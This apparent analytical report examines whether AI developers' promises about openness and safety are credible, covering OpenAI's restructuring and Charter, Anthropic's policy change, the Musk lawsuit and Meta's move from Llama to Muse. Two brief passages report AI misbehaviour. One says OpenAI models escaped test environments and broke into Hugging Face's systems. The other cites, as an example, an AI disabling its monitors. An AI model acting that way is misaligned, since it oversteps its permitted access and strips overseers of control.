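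The government in this example has a reason to break its promise later, even though it didn't lie and its values haven't changed. The promise was useful because it got companies to act, and once they have acted, keeping it is mostly a disadvantage. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are hard to change.

A developer's promise about openness also leads other people to act. Donors give money, researchers accept jobs, and lawmakers may decide a new law is unnecessary. By the time the developer has to keep the promise, it already has most of these benefits. The table applies this to two opposite promises, using invented values.

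| Promise | Value to the developer of breaking it | Value of keeping it | Penalty needed if enforcement is certain | Penalty needed if the chance of enforcement is one in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To close when systems become dangerous | 5 (it stays open) | 2 (it closes) | More than 3 | More than 12 |
| To share the benefits of advanced AI | 20 (it keeps them) | 8 (it shares them) | More than 12 | More than 48 |

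A developer's promise to close its models later can be hard to keep, because staying open can be worth more to the developer. Openness brings in users and free help from outside programmers, while most of the harm falls on other people. Meta made roughly this kind of promise about its open weights.

The penalty for not sharing must also grow with the value of the benefits. If advanced AI turns out to be ten times as valuable, keeping the benefits is worth 200 and sharing them is worth 80, so the penalty must exceed 120. A fixed penalty of 15 would have been enough at the original values of 20 and 8 but is far too small here, so a promise backed by a fixed penalty becomes less reliable as the benefits grow.

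Breaking a promise can damage a company's reputation even if no court enforces the promise. The threat of that damage deters a company most when it expects to need other people's trust for years, as a start-up does when it is hiring. A developer that thinks it is about to build a system far more powerful than anyone else's may not expect to need that trust much longer.

The values in the first row can also be reversed. A frontier developer that sells access to its models usually earns more by keeping its methods and weights to itself. If closing is worth 5 to the developer and staying open is worth 2, it will close without being forced to. Its promise to stay open until there is real danger is then hard to believe, because it gains by closing early and citing safety as the reason. OpenAI has been in roughly this position since GPT-4. A company that gives away weights to catch up with the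 leaders gains from staying open, so the promise to doubt is its promise to close later.

### Bostrom's dilemma

A developer's promise to stay open conflicts with a promise to close later. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* points out that openness can't be a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. If the developer makes its openness irreversible, rivals have more reason to trust it, but it can't close when its methods become dangerous.

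Suppose a developer with the payoffs in the table sets up a penalty of 15 for itself if it ever stops being open. Keeping the benefits of advanced AI is then worth 5 (20 − 15) and sharing them is worth 8, so the developer shares them. But closing for safety is then worth −13 (2 − 15) and staying open is worth 5, so the same penalty also makes the developer go on publishing dangerous work.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by promising money instead of technology. Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in one another, so that each would gain from a rival's success. A developer could then close its research and still owe others part of the profits. Sharing profits also fits what Sutskever told Musk in 2016, that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed.

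OpenAI tried something similar when it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors could earn only a limited return, and the non-profit would get whatever was left. A 2026 court ruling in Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the limits. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for the right to up to $20 billion of the profits, and the overall limit was more than $250 billion. When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, its return on that investment was initially limited to $60 billion, but the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

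When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the non-profit shares in the company. Those shares were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. The non-profit may well be better off with the shares if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Suppose it owns a quarter of the company, and that under the old arrangement investors would have received the first $250 billion of profits and the non-profit the rest. The non-profit does better with the shares as long as total profits stay below about $333 billion. If profits reach $1 trillion, it gets $250 billion from the shares, but would have got $750 billion under the old arrangement. OpenAI thus gave up its promise for the case in which it would have had the most to share, as one would expect from the theory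 of time inconsistency.

### Who can enforce a promise

Economists call an arrangement that makes breaking a promise costly or impossible a commitment device. AI developers have used several.

| Commitment device | Who could enforce it | How developers or investors have weakened it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Charter or published principles | Nobody, unless a law or agreement refers to them | A developer can publish new principles that leave out the old promises |
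| Non-profit control | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | Investors made funding depend on changing the structure, and the two boards overlap |
| Contract | The parties that signed it | The parties can rewrite it, and the public isn't one of them |
| Open licence | People who already have the released work | It doesn't cover the developer's next model |
| Law | Regulators and courts | A developer can promise less in the documents that the law covers |
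| Outside audit | The auditor can report problems, but needs a law or contract to stop anything | The developer decides what the auditor sees, and when |

Non-profit control seemed the most powerful of these at OpenAI, because the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in 2023 after complaints that he wasn't "consistently candid" with its members. *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026) recounts that he returned after a staff revolt and that new members have since taken over the board. In 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The board kept its formal powers in both cases, but using them against employees or investors now risked serious consequences.

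Years earlier, some of OpenAI's founders had expected that they would want a different structure. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the non-profit, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a for-profit company with a public purpose three months later, he added, "then it was a lie". The for-profit subsidiary followed 16 months after the notes. The notes give only one side of a long negotiation, and the non-profit still controlled the subsidiary, but Brockman could evidently tell that the promise might not last.

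In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware restored some control over OpenAI by letting it restructure in return for 20 concessions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, and a committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking questions.

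So the committee has some power, but outsiders know little about how it uses it. As Not For Private Gain notes, all its members are part-time, and in September 2026 there was no public evidence that it had its own staff. Kolter was still the only director on the non-profit's board who wasn't also on the company's, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint another. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

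Contracts can commit a developer quite firmly, but OpenAI's best-documented contract committed it to being less open. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, and OpenAI couldn't make the model open source during that year. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

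An open licence is firmer still, but it covers only what a developer has already released. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and can't withdraw that licence from people who follow its terms. But OpenAI can release its next model under stricter terms or not release it at all.

Laws can protect people who never signed a contract with a developer. SB 53, a California law of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The new framework lacks the commitment to stop further development at the Critical level, largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, and provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests.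 OpenAI still publishes the stricter Preparedness Framework, but California can penalise the company for breaking the weaker one. A company will naturally promise less when the promise is enforceable, so lawmakers who want a particular commitment may have to write it into the law.

The size of the penalty matters too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, one ten-thousandth of Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI. The EU AI Act is better designed because its fines grow with the company, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. In the illustration above, though, the penalty has to exceed 60% of what the developer gains by keeping the benefits of AI for itself.

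### OpenAI's Charter and its 2026 principles

OpenAI has revised its public aims quite often. Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) covers the changes up to February 2026. On 26 April, Altman set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

Altman's principles mostly concern access to OpenAI's products. He wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" and to prevent a few companies from controlling superintelligence. Desmarais (2026) read the document as a shift away from AGI towards a broader rollout of the technology, though Altman still says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He does not promise to publish research, and he drops both the Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less and its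 part about sharing more safety, policy and standards research.

The most demanding promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise is very vulnerable to time inconsistency, because OpenAI would have to keep it when it had spent the most and was nearly at its goal. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough. In 2026 Altman did not repeat the promise. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further.

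The new principles don't formally replace the Charter. Altman doesn't mention it, and it was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June, two months later. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements with the attorneys general also require OpenAI's company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. The Charter may therefore have more legal weight than the new principles. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise to stop and assist, and to explain how it would carry out that promise.

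Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. That promise is useful, but leaving out so much of the Charter without mentioning it is a poor start. He also expected that OpenAI might at times have to give users less freedom for the sake of resilience. This repeats the idea of closing later, now applied to access, and still without a test or date. He wrote that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was obviously misplaced in retrospect.

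### Promises that depend on rivals

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

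There's a reasonable argument for this clause. If criminals can already get a dangerous capability from a careless company, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent less harm but still inconvenience honest users. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. If several developers had similar clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules to just above the level of the least careful company. A developer tempted to release something dangerous would also know that its rivals might soon lower their standards, which would make its own look less bad.

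Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone while others carry on may not make anyone safer. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

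This reasoning is consistent with Bostrom's argument that a pause is useful only to a developer with enough of a lead to finish its safety work. It also removes most of the original promise's value. Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, and outsiders could reasonably take it to mean that Anthropic would stop even if stopping put it at a disadvantage. Now each company can keep going because the others do. Anthropic still withheld Claude Mythos from the public a few weeks after dropping the promise, so the change didn't make it reckless. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that would have required such restraint.

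### What Musk v. Altman decided about openness

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance so far to find out whether a court would enforce a promise of openness. He claimed that he gave OpenAI about $38 million on the condition that it be open source and remain a non-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the evidence unclear but refused to dismiss the claim before trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Her ruling noted that OpenAI's founders had agreed it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that "seek to" promised only an attempt.

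The ruling also dealt with who may enforce such a promise. Musk argued that his donations created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them for a stated purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court allowed people with a special interest in a trust to sue as well. OpenAI argued that a donor doesn't have such an interest, but the judge disagreed. If other courts follow her, donors to an AI developer may be able to enforce promises that its users and the general public can't.

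At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, while OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk, who by then had his own AI company, was trying to hurt a competitor (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury didn't have to choose between these arguments because, under the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued too late and, if he had, skip the question of whether OpenAI broke the trust (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*).

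*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI promised to be open or broke that promise.

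A ruling may still come, though probably not soon. Musk asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately, but she hadn't granted one when Mondaq described the case later in 2026. The claims still before her mostly concern competition, as does a separate case in Texas. The Texas case goes to trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

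A time limit on suing is poorly suited to promises that can be broken gradually. If a donor sues over the first withheld model, the developer will argue that one model proves nothing, but if the donor waits for a clear pattern, it may be too late to sue. Musk complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft's exclusive licence for GPT-3 seemed like "the opposite of open", but he didn't file the federal lawsuit until August 2024.

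### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on voluntary commitments they had made to the US government, using what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

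A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so these results may understate compliance, though they do show how little outsiders can verify. Any plan to close later also depends on the developer keeping its promises about security, because a developer that can't protect its weights can't really withhold them.

The American chemical industry offers some evidence about promises without penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied companies that had joined Responsible Care, a voluntary programme to improve the industry's environmental and safety record. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme didn't necessarily cause this, since companies with worse records may have had more reason to join. But the public could infer very little from a company's membership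 about how it would behave.

### When a change is a revision and when it is a default

Holding developers to every promise forever would be foolish. When OpenAI promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish, nobody knew what its later models could do. If it had bound itself to publish everything, it might now have to explain how it trained Astra to break into well-protected software. Kydland and Prescott's case for fixed rules is also strongest when people know enough to write a good rule in advance, and in AI they often don't. Altman similarly wrote in April that the only way to cope with a very unpredictable future is to be ready to update one's positions.

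A company can describe almost any broken promise as an update. One check is whether the company already knew the reason for the change when it made the promise. OpenAI's founders had realised by 2017 that building AGI would take a great deal of money, so the need for capital was not new when the company removed its limits on profit in 2025. The attorneys general did review the new structure, which makes the change easier to defend than if OpenAI had acted alone.

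GPT-4 is a mixed case. OpenAI cited both safety and competition as reasons for withholding the training details. The safety reason was consistent with the Charter, but the Charter hadn't mentioned competition. Anthropic's change is also mixed. Competition wasn't new in 2026, but Anthropic may have learned that its rivals were closer, or less willing to follow its example, than it had hoped.

Timing matters too, because revising a rule well before it applies gives other people time to object, while revising it on the day it becomes burdensome looks more like evading an obligation. OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September without having done so. This broke its commitment, though the breach was fairly mild, since OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and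 had slowed some of its training. Stricter rules were needed, and OpenAI did make its practice stricter, so it deserves less suspicion than a company whose revisions only ever loosen its obligations.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes changes visible but does little about time inconsistency, because the developer can still loosen a rule when it becomes burdensome. A notice period would do more. For example, a contract or law could let developers tighten a safety rule at once but make them wait a year before loosening it. It could also let them withhold their methods at once for safety reasons, with an outside body checking those reasons afterwards, but require notice before they withhold methods for commercial reasons.

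## Meta's conditional commitment to open weights

Meta gave fairly early notice that it might stop releasing weights. In April 2024, while Meta was giving away its Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described what would make it stop. Two years later, Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

### The two conditions of April 2024

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta built. If there was a qualitative change in what a model could do, he said, and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". The interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*, came out the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models.

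Patel asked what sort of change he meant. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, and said the question was which harmful behaviours Meta could not mitigate. Patel objected that people who have the weights can train the safeguards away. He gave the example of a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that some people would strip out the protections. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the training, and hoped that other people's AI would keep bad actors in check, as when a strong AI protects a computer system from a weaker one. He said he didn't know whether the same would hold for biological weapons.

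This makes the condition stricter than it sounds. If Meta can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, it should stop releasing weights well before it stops offering a model on its own servers.

Zuckerberg also gave a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would open a model that had cost $10 billion if tests showed it was safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. Meta had earlier published the designs of its servers and data centres, and because other companies adopted them, suppliers produced more of the equipment and prices fell. Zuckerberg said this had saved Meta billions. If outside programmers found a way to run Meta's models 10% more cheaply, he expected Meta to save billions again.

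But he pointed out that Meta doesn't publish the code for Instagram, because Instagram is the product. If the model itself became more of a product, opening it would be "a trickier economic calculation". He didn't think Meta was in that position yet.

### The letters of 2024 and 2025

Zuckerberg made the business case in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that did sell access. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters argued that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free and powerful model. Both explanations can be true, since a company that doesn't sell models can use free weights to reduce its rivals' sales.

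A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, considered the wording a significant shift. The wording is consistent with what Zuckerberg had told Patel, but this time he mentioned only the safety condition, and he still didn't say what would count as too dangerous.

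### Meta's framework and its revision

By then Meta had put its criteria for open release in writing. In 2024 Patel had told Zuckerberg that he wished Meta would write down which concrete findings would rule out an open release, and Zuckerberg called this a fair point. The following month Meta signed an international set of safety commitments that required it to define thresholds for intolerable risk. It published these in its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), which it replaced with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026.

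Both versions start from catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. In cybersecurity, these include automated break-ins to company networks, automated attacks through unknown flaws in popular software, and very large-scale scams. In biology and chemistry, they range from unskilled people obtaining known weapons to experts developing new ones. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone could cause it, and tests how much a model would help.

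| Level | Test in February 2025 | What Meta would do | Test in April 2026 | What Meta will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario but doesn't make it possible | Not release it, and try to reduce the risk to moderate | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy it once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
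| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development until it finds adequate safeguards | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Continue development only if safeguards keep the risk acceptable |

The second version changed the default from stopping to continuing with safeguards. The wording for High models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the first version also allowed Meta to release a High model after reducing its risk to moderate, and to resume work on a Critical one after finding adequate safeguards.

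Meta also made some of its tests stricter. Under the first version, a model uniquely enabled an attack only if the attack wouldn't happen without that model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would meet this test. Under version 2, the test is mostly whether the model would be a material factor. Both versions leave out harms that people could already cause with existing tools, but version 2 doesn't count general-purpose AI as an existing tool. This keeps new AI models from raising the baseline, a problem that weakens many comparisons of marginal risk.

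In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy criticised the first version of the framework for considering only misuse by people. Version 2 also covers loss of control, such as an AI disabling the systems that monitor it.

### How the framework treats open weights

Neither version has a separate level at which Meta must stop releasing weights. Version 2 requires Meta to judge a model in the setting where people will use it. For a model on its own servers, Meta considers attackers who try to trick the model through the normal interface. For an open-weight model, Meta also considers attackers who train the model further, and must do such training itself to find out how dangerous the model could become. The same model can therefore be acceptable in Meta's app but rated High if people can download its weights.

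Meta's cyber tests, for example, start with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. The test is sensitive because a model that succeeds on only 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High until it has been tested on harder, more realistic attacks.

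Some of the biological criteria make sense only for models that Meta hosts. For example, Meta says a model above the moderate level should give safe responses to at least 80% of requests in a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use known tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier models. But Meta can learn very little from them about a model with open weights, because users can remove its refusals.

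The framework also restricts what Meta may release but doesn't require it to release anything. Under version 2, final decisions may take account of factors other than catastrophic risk, so Meta can withhold a harmless model for commercial reasons and still comply. In the first version, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The corresponding passage of version 2 still describes openness as a benefit but omits that intention.

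### From Llama to Muse

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it revised the framework. The model came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta had set up the previous summer. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, which had received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings.

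| Model | Date | Weights | Meta's position on openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Released | Openness helps outside developers and Meta |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Released | As for Llama 3 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld | It hopes to open later versions |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Released | Wide access guards against concentrated power |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Summer 2026 | Promised in August | As for Glimmer |
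| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch | It hadn't decided |

Meta withheld its model's weights in April. Quartz (2026) reported that it also kept the architecture and code private, and was considering paid or limited access for selected partners through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If that is accurate, rivals would have found the methods very useful. Releasing the weights would have revealed the architecture to them, though not the full training method.

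Meta explained the April decision mostly as a matter of timing. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models. In August he said Meta would resume open releases now that the new lab was up and running, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). A new team may reasonably want to finish its first model before preparing a public version, but this reason differs from both conditions he gave Patel.

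On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It also promised to open a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a 14-page letter. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* summarised the letter as an argument that distributing AI widely protects people against concentrated power. He made the same argument to Patel in 2024, saying he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a uniquely strong AI than about a widely available one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that critics derided the new letter as fantastical.

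Zuckerberg also wanted the US government to lower the barriers to open models. The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* reported that he called for changes in the government's approach to training data and distillation, and argued that restrictions could make it harder for American developers to compete with foreign ones. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasted his position with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against distillation.

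Each company's position suits its own business. Companies with the strongest models lose the most when others distill them, while a company that is catching up gains if it is allowed to distill its rivals' models. Zuckerberg may still be right that American open-weight developers suffer if they follow rules that their foreign competitors ignore.

### How well the safety condition explains the change

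There is some evidence that danger played a part in the April decision. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found elevated risks before safeguards were applied, including in biology and chemistry, and judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That judgment didn't cover releasing the weights. Meta attributed the model's refusals to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Only the filtering would still offer much protection once people could download the weights, so a model that was safe in Meta AI could well have failed an assessment for open release.

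Meta's later decisions make danger a less convincing explanation for withholding the original Muse Spark's weights. On 9 July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) stated that, without safeguards, the company couldn't rule out High risk in either cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. A month later, Meta promised to open the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the original had been too dangerous to open, a later and presumably more capable version should have been harder to open.

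The "version" of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta promised could leave out dangerous knowledge that the hosted model has. Or Meta may have decided after harder tests that the risk was lower than it had feared. Version 2 of the framework requires Meta to update a model's preparedness report when the model moves from closed to open release. The report should include the results of training the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Those results would be much better evidence about Meta's motives than the letters.

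Competition explains the sequence somewhat better than safety does. Meta gave away Glimmer, a small model, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it hadn't decided whether to release the weights, but still planned to open 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the new model was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So Meta was least willing to commit to opening the model closest to the frontier, as a company worried about danger would also be. But safety explains less well why Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed and then promised to open its successor.

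Meta moved away from open weights while it was still behind its competitors, so the explanation that it stayed open until it caught up doesn't quite fit either. When Muse Spark came out, a Meta executive conceded that it had gaps compared with the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Life After Llama*, a commentary on the launch, noted that the model was strong on some health and multimodal tests but weaker at coding and agentic work.

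The poor reception of Llama 4 probably contributed indirectly to Meta's decision to withhold the weights of its next model. A company loses little by giving away a disappointing model, so the reception alone was no reason to stop releasing weights. But Llama 4 had shown that releasing weights didn't guarantee Meta a leading place among developers, and Meta then spent nine months rebuilding its methods. Afterward, it had more valuable technology to protect and more reason to earn back what it had spent.

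### What paid access does to the business case

SiliconANGLE reported that by September, Meta was charging for access to its most powerful models. The main premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, that Meta doesn't sell access to its models, therefore no longer holds. Meta still earns most of its money from advertising, but anyone who can download Muse Spark can run it without paying Meta, and other companies can sell access to it for less than Meta charges.

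Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta spends $100 billion on running its models, and outsiders' improvements to an open model would cut that by 10%. If Meta doesn't sell access to the model, opening it saves the full $10 billion. If Meta would otherwise make a $15 billion profit from selling access, and an open release would eliminate that profit, opening the model leaves it $5 billion worse off. But if opening a smaller model brings half the savings without reducing sales of access to the large one, Meta gains $5 billion by opening only the smaller model.

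Meta's behaviour since August looks much like the last option. Outsiders working on Glimmer can find cheaper ways to run models, and Meta can use many of their techniques on the models it keeps closed. It could also open each large model once it has a better one to sell. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that 1.3 cost the same as its predecessor. Customers would therefore have little reason to keep paying Meta for the older model, even if it stayed closed.

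Another of Zuckerberg's arguments does not require open weights. He told Patel that Apple had stopped Meta from launching features on phones, and that he didn't want a few AI companies to have the same power over what Meta could build. Meta avoids this dependence by having its own model, whether or not anyone else can download it. Openness helps outside developers who would otherwise depend on Meta, and they now have to wait for whichever models Meta decides to release.

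Zuckerberg's commercial condition has predicted Meta's decisions better than his safety condition. He had warned that opening a model would be harder to justify once it became the product, and Meta became less willing to open its best models as it started selling them. In 2024, when openness served Meta's interests, one might have expected the opposite time inconsistency, with Meta keeping its models open despite having promised to close them under certain conditions.

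In August, Zuckerberg said an independent board at Meta would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. This could make the safety condition more credible, because someone other than the managers selling the model would check it. But a board that reviews only releases would not check whether Meta had a good safety reason for keeping a model closed.

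## Closing alone and closing together

When Meta or any other developer withholds a method, other companies may have worked out the same thing, and any of them can still publish it. What one company achieves by closing therefore depends on how many others have the method and what they do with it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described the general problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each cares about the common good and will publish only if that seems beneficial on balance. Some will overestimate the benefit and others underestimate it. Since one publication is enough to release the discovery, the most optimistic person decides for the group. The problem doesn't require greed or bad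 faith, and it gets worse as the group grows.

If n holders of a method each publish it with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that it comes out is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 10%.

| Holders of the method | Chance of release | Chance if one holder commits to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

A company that is one of ten holders can rule out publishing and still reduce the chance of release by only four percentage points.

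Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep this secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought secrecy was keeping the public from properly scrutinizing nuclear policy.

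The formula gives every holder the same chance of publishing, but AI developers differ. A company that sells access to its models has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, so its chance of publishing may be well below 10%. DeepSeek has published both weights and methods, so its chance is presumably much higher. If even one holder is almost certain to publish, restraint by the others does almost nothing to prevent publication.

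### When withholding alone still helps

A developer with a large lead may be the only one that has a method, so no one else can publish it until they catch up. Because methods spread quickly, this may last only a few months. It could last longer if few others are likely to find the idea.

A developer may also influence others by its example. Suppose one of five holders announces that it is withholding a method, and this halves the chance that each of the others will publish. The chance of release falls from 41% to 19%, compared with 34% if the other four ignore the announcement. Something like this happened with GPT-2, when other groups that could reproduce the model chose staged releases of their own. But to set an example, a developer has to say that it is withholding something, which tells its rivals that there is something to find.

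### Ways for a group to decide

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can follow it by pooling what they know, allowing for the unilateralist's curse in their own judgement, or deferring to a group decision.

These methods can make a very large difference to the chance of release. Suppose publishing a method would be harmful, and each of five holders has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of release is as follows.

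| How the five holders decide | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each publishes if its own estimate is positive | 41% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate is positive by at least one standard deviation of the usual error | 5.5% |
| They hold a majority vote and all obey it | 0.9% |
| They pool their evidence and all act on the average estimate | 0.2% |

Holders can adopt the second rule without talking to each other. Someone who finds that several competent people could have published but didn't should take their silence as a warning. The rule works less well for AI companies, because a rival may stay silent only to protect its profits.

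The last two rules require cooperation. Pooling works this well only if the holders share their evidence honestly and don't all make the same mistake. A group also has to avoid giving every member a veto. If five companies must all approve before anyone publishes a useful safety technique, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there's a 41% chance that at least one will block it.

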